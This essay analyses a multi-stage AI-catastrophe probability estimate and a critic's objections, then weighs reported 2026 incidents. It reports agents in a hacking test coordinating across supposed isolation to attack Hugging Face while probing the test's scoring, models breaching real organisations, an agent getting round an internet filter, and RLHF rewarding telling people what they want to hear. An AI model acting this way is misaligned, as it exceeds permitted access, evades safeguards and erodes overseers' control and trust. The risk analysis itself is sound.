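Harms suggests merging the second and third rows. By Adelstein's figures, the chance that AI turns out safe one way or the other is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91%, and Harms asks whether a single stage with that number would be more natural. The merging test here is whether Adelstein would say 91% if someone asked him only whether developers will manage to make superintelligence safe. If he would say 80%, his total becomes 5.8%. If the evidence for the third row only repeated the evidence for the second, the merged figure would be 70% and the total 8.6%.

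Adelstein also gives evidence that isn't a repeat. He expects that AI systems will help with the research, that researchers will learn to read what a model is thinking, and that they can build lie detectors for AI and set traps to see whether a system misbehaves when it believes nobody can stop it. Harms answers these points separately. He says that catching an AI in a plot doesn't tell anyone how to fix it, and that some pioneers of reading models' internal workings have lowered their ambitions. He also compares alignment to security, where checking 90% of the code that a suspicious contractor wrote for your bank doesn't make the money 90% safe. These are arguments about AI that a reader who knows the field can weigh, and they undermine the third row without relying on the word "fallacy".

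The fourth row may involve another double count. Adelstein lists a global ban among the reasons superintelligence might never arrive, and his fourth row also ends with people banning AI after a near miss. If the 10% in the first row already includes bans that follow a scare, then people have so far failed to ban AI in the worlds that reach the fourth row, and the 60% should be a little lower.

### The remaining objections

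Harms calls the 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence "a wild take" because Adelstein told him it extends into the very distant future. He doesn't press the point, since Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban and so agree that people might not build it. The table shows that the number makes little difference.

On the 70% for ordinary training, he doubts that RLHF will still be important when somebody builds superintelligence. He also thinks RLHF rewards an AI for telling people what they want to hear, so slaveholders who used it would have taught their AI to argue for slavery.

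A commenter under Harms's essay, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* (2026), pointed out that Adelstein was probably using "RLHF" as shorthand for current safety training in general. AI companies have added other techniques, including some in which an AI does the rating by following written principles. Harms agreed, and added a note saying that much of his section might "fall flat" if the commenter was right. When someone else defended him by saying that Adelstein hadn't used the term consistently, Harms said he should still have considered this possibility and asked. Adelstein also qualified his claim that existing AI models were "nice and friendly". After Harms brought up some that weren't, Adelstein said it was more that existing models lacked the ability to act on goals of their own.

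Harms's objection to the 20% in the last row is also about conditioning. Adelstein thinks an AI might need to run experiments that people would notice. Harms replies that at this stage we are already assuming that nobody has stopped the AI, so being noticed may not matter. Even if Harms is completely right, the total rises only to 3.2%.

In response to the 60% estimate for a shutdown, Harms lists five things that have to go right. The AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, band together to stop it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. He quotes Adelstein's own line that five things, each with an 80% chance, all happen only about one time in three.

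This works as a joke at Adelstein's expense, because anyone who relies on that arithmetic to make disaster unlikely should accept it when it makes a rescue unlikely too. But as an argument that 60% is too high, it is the move that Harms spends the essay attacking. He splits one stage into five and gives each a middling number, without asking whether people who had noticed the danger and banded together would be more likely to win. The five would have to average about 90% to reach 60%, which isn't absurd on its face. Harms therefore does badly on the sixth question for a critic, which is whether she applies the charge to estimates she likes. His objection to one of the five steps is stronger. Adelstein cites the reaction against nuclear power after Chernobyl as a precedent for a lasting ban, and Harms replies that the world kept its nuclear plants and went on building them.

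Adelstein wavers on this row. Later in the same review, he puts the chance that warning shots lead to a ban at "around coinflip odds". His total would be 3.2% with a 50% chance of a ban, and 4.3% with Harms's one in three.

Harms ends by recommending two stages instead of five: people might not build superintelligence, and if they do, it might turn out fine. Adelstein's numbers imply a 97% chance that it would turn out fine, and it would be useful to ask him directly whether he believes that. Harms gives no figure of his own, but he guesses in a footnote that Yudkowsky would put the chance of catastrophe at about 99% if people build a strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment. A bias in multiplying five numbers can't explain the gap between a 3% and a 99% chance of catastrophe.

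In *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026), an episode of the online debate show Doom Debates, the host challenged Adelstein's estimate as a possible "Type 2 Conjunction Fallacy", another name for the multiple-stage fallacy. Adelstein kept defending his figure. A few days after the recording, the host commented on Harms's essay that he had warned Adelstein that the fallacy was a huge trap and that arguments like his "almost never work", but hadn't been able to pin down the problem with the stages as Harms had. The host and Harms agree about the risk and used the same label, but only Harms identified a specific mistake that Adelstein could check.

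### Near misses in the summer of 2026

Once a forecaster has named a stage, events can provide evidence about it. In his fourth row, Adelstein says that if AI is dangerous, it will probably do something alarming before it is strong enough to win, and people will probably respond by shutting it down. Between July and September 2026, several AI agents did alarming things.

On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried out the 11–13 July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). The agents were taking part in a test of hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated their behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another exchanged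 more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

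The companies did stop some of their work. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a wider pause on training and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked this pause to an agent that had got round an internet filter on 20 September (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). At the end of the month Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of its next model (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

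Adelstein could fairly cite these events in support of his view. He had said he would be very surprised if AI went from harmless to destroying the world with nothing in between, and these events were an intermediate step. Outsiders and the companies noticed them, and developers held back products worth a great deal of money.

Harms could just as fairly cite them as support, having predicted that a warning would be unlikely to produce a worldwide ban. Each company decided for itself what to pause, and the August pauses lasted weeks. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (AFP, *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), between its first and second pauses. President Trump promised never to hold the industry back (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

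Both claims are reasonable because they concern different parts of the same stage. Harms's list of five conditions is a poor way to calculate a probability but a useful way to sort the evidence.

| What the shutdown stage needs | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|
| An AI does something frightening | Yes, though on a small scale |
| People notice | Yes, but sometimes weeks or months late |
| They act together to stop it | Companies paused separately |
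| They succeed | They contained these agents, which were far from being able to overpower anyone |
| They ban the technology until it is safe | No |

The events are also a poor test of the 60%, because Adelstein never said that incidents of this size would lead to a ban. He thought small warnings might pass without a major shutdown, and said he expected some larger than Chernobyl before AI could take over. When Harms asked for his "minimum viable warning shot", Adelstein said it might be the first time an AI commits a murder or runs a long-standing criminal enterprise. A three-day attack on a company is neither. We would expect a summer much like this one whether the right figure for the shutdown stage were 20% or 60%, so the summer's events shouldn't move anyone far from either number.

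It may be stronger evidence about another row, Adelstein's 70% chance that ordinary training is enough. He supported that number partly by pointing out that AI models so far had been well behaved, and hundreds of agents joining an attack is evidence against that, even if they were only trying to understand a scoring system. Suppose that, after the summer's events, a reader lowers the chance that ordinary training is enough from 70% to 50% and raises the chance of a timely shutdown from 60% to 70%. The total rises from 2.6% to 3.2%. Someone who looked only at the pauses would have thought the news was good for Adelstein's estimate.

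Some forecasters have already used the events in this way. After the incidents, one Effective Altruism Forum user who also breaks the risk into parts wrote that it was too early to tell whether the new interest from companies and officials would fix the problem. He gave it a 30% chance because he still doubted that developers could identify and contain a rogue superintelligence in time. But he was more optimistic than a year earlier, because it now seemed more likely that the dangers would appear gradually. Replacing Adelstein's 60% with this 30% gives a total of 4.5%.

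Adelstein's minimum warning shot would be a better test if it happened. He hasn't said how soon a ban would have to follow, so he and Harms would need to agree on a deadline beforehand. Otherwise, one of them could always say the ban was still coming. If an AI killed someone on purpose, governments did nothing by the deadline, and Adelstein cut his 60% to 20%, his total would double to 5.2%.
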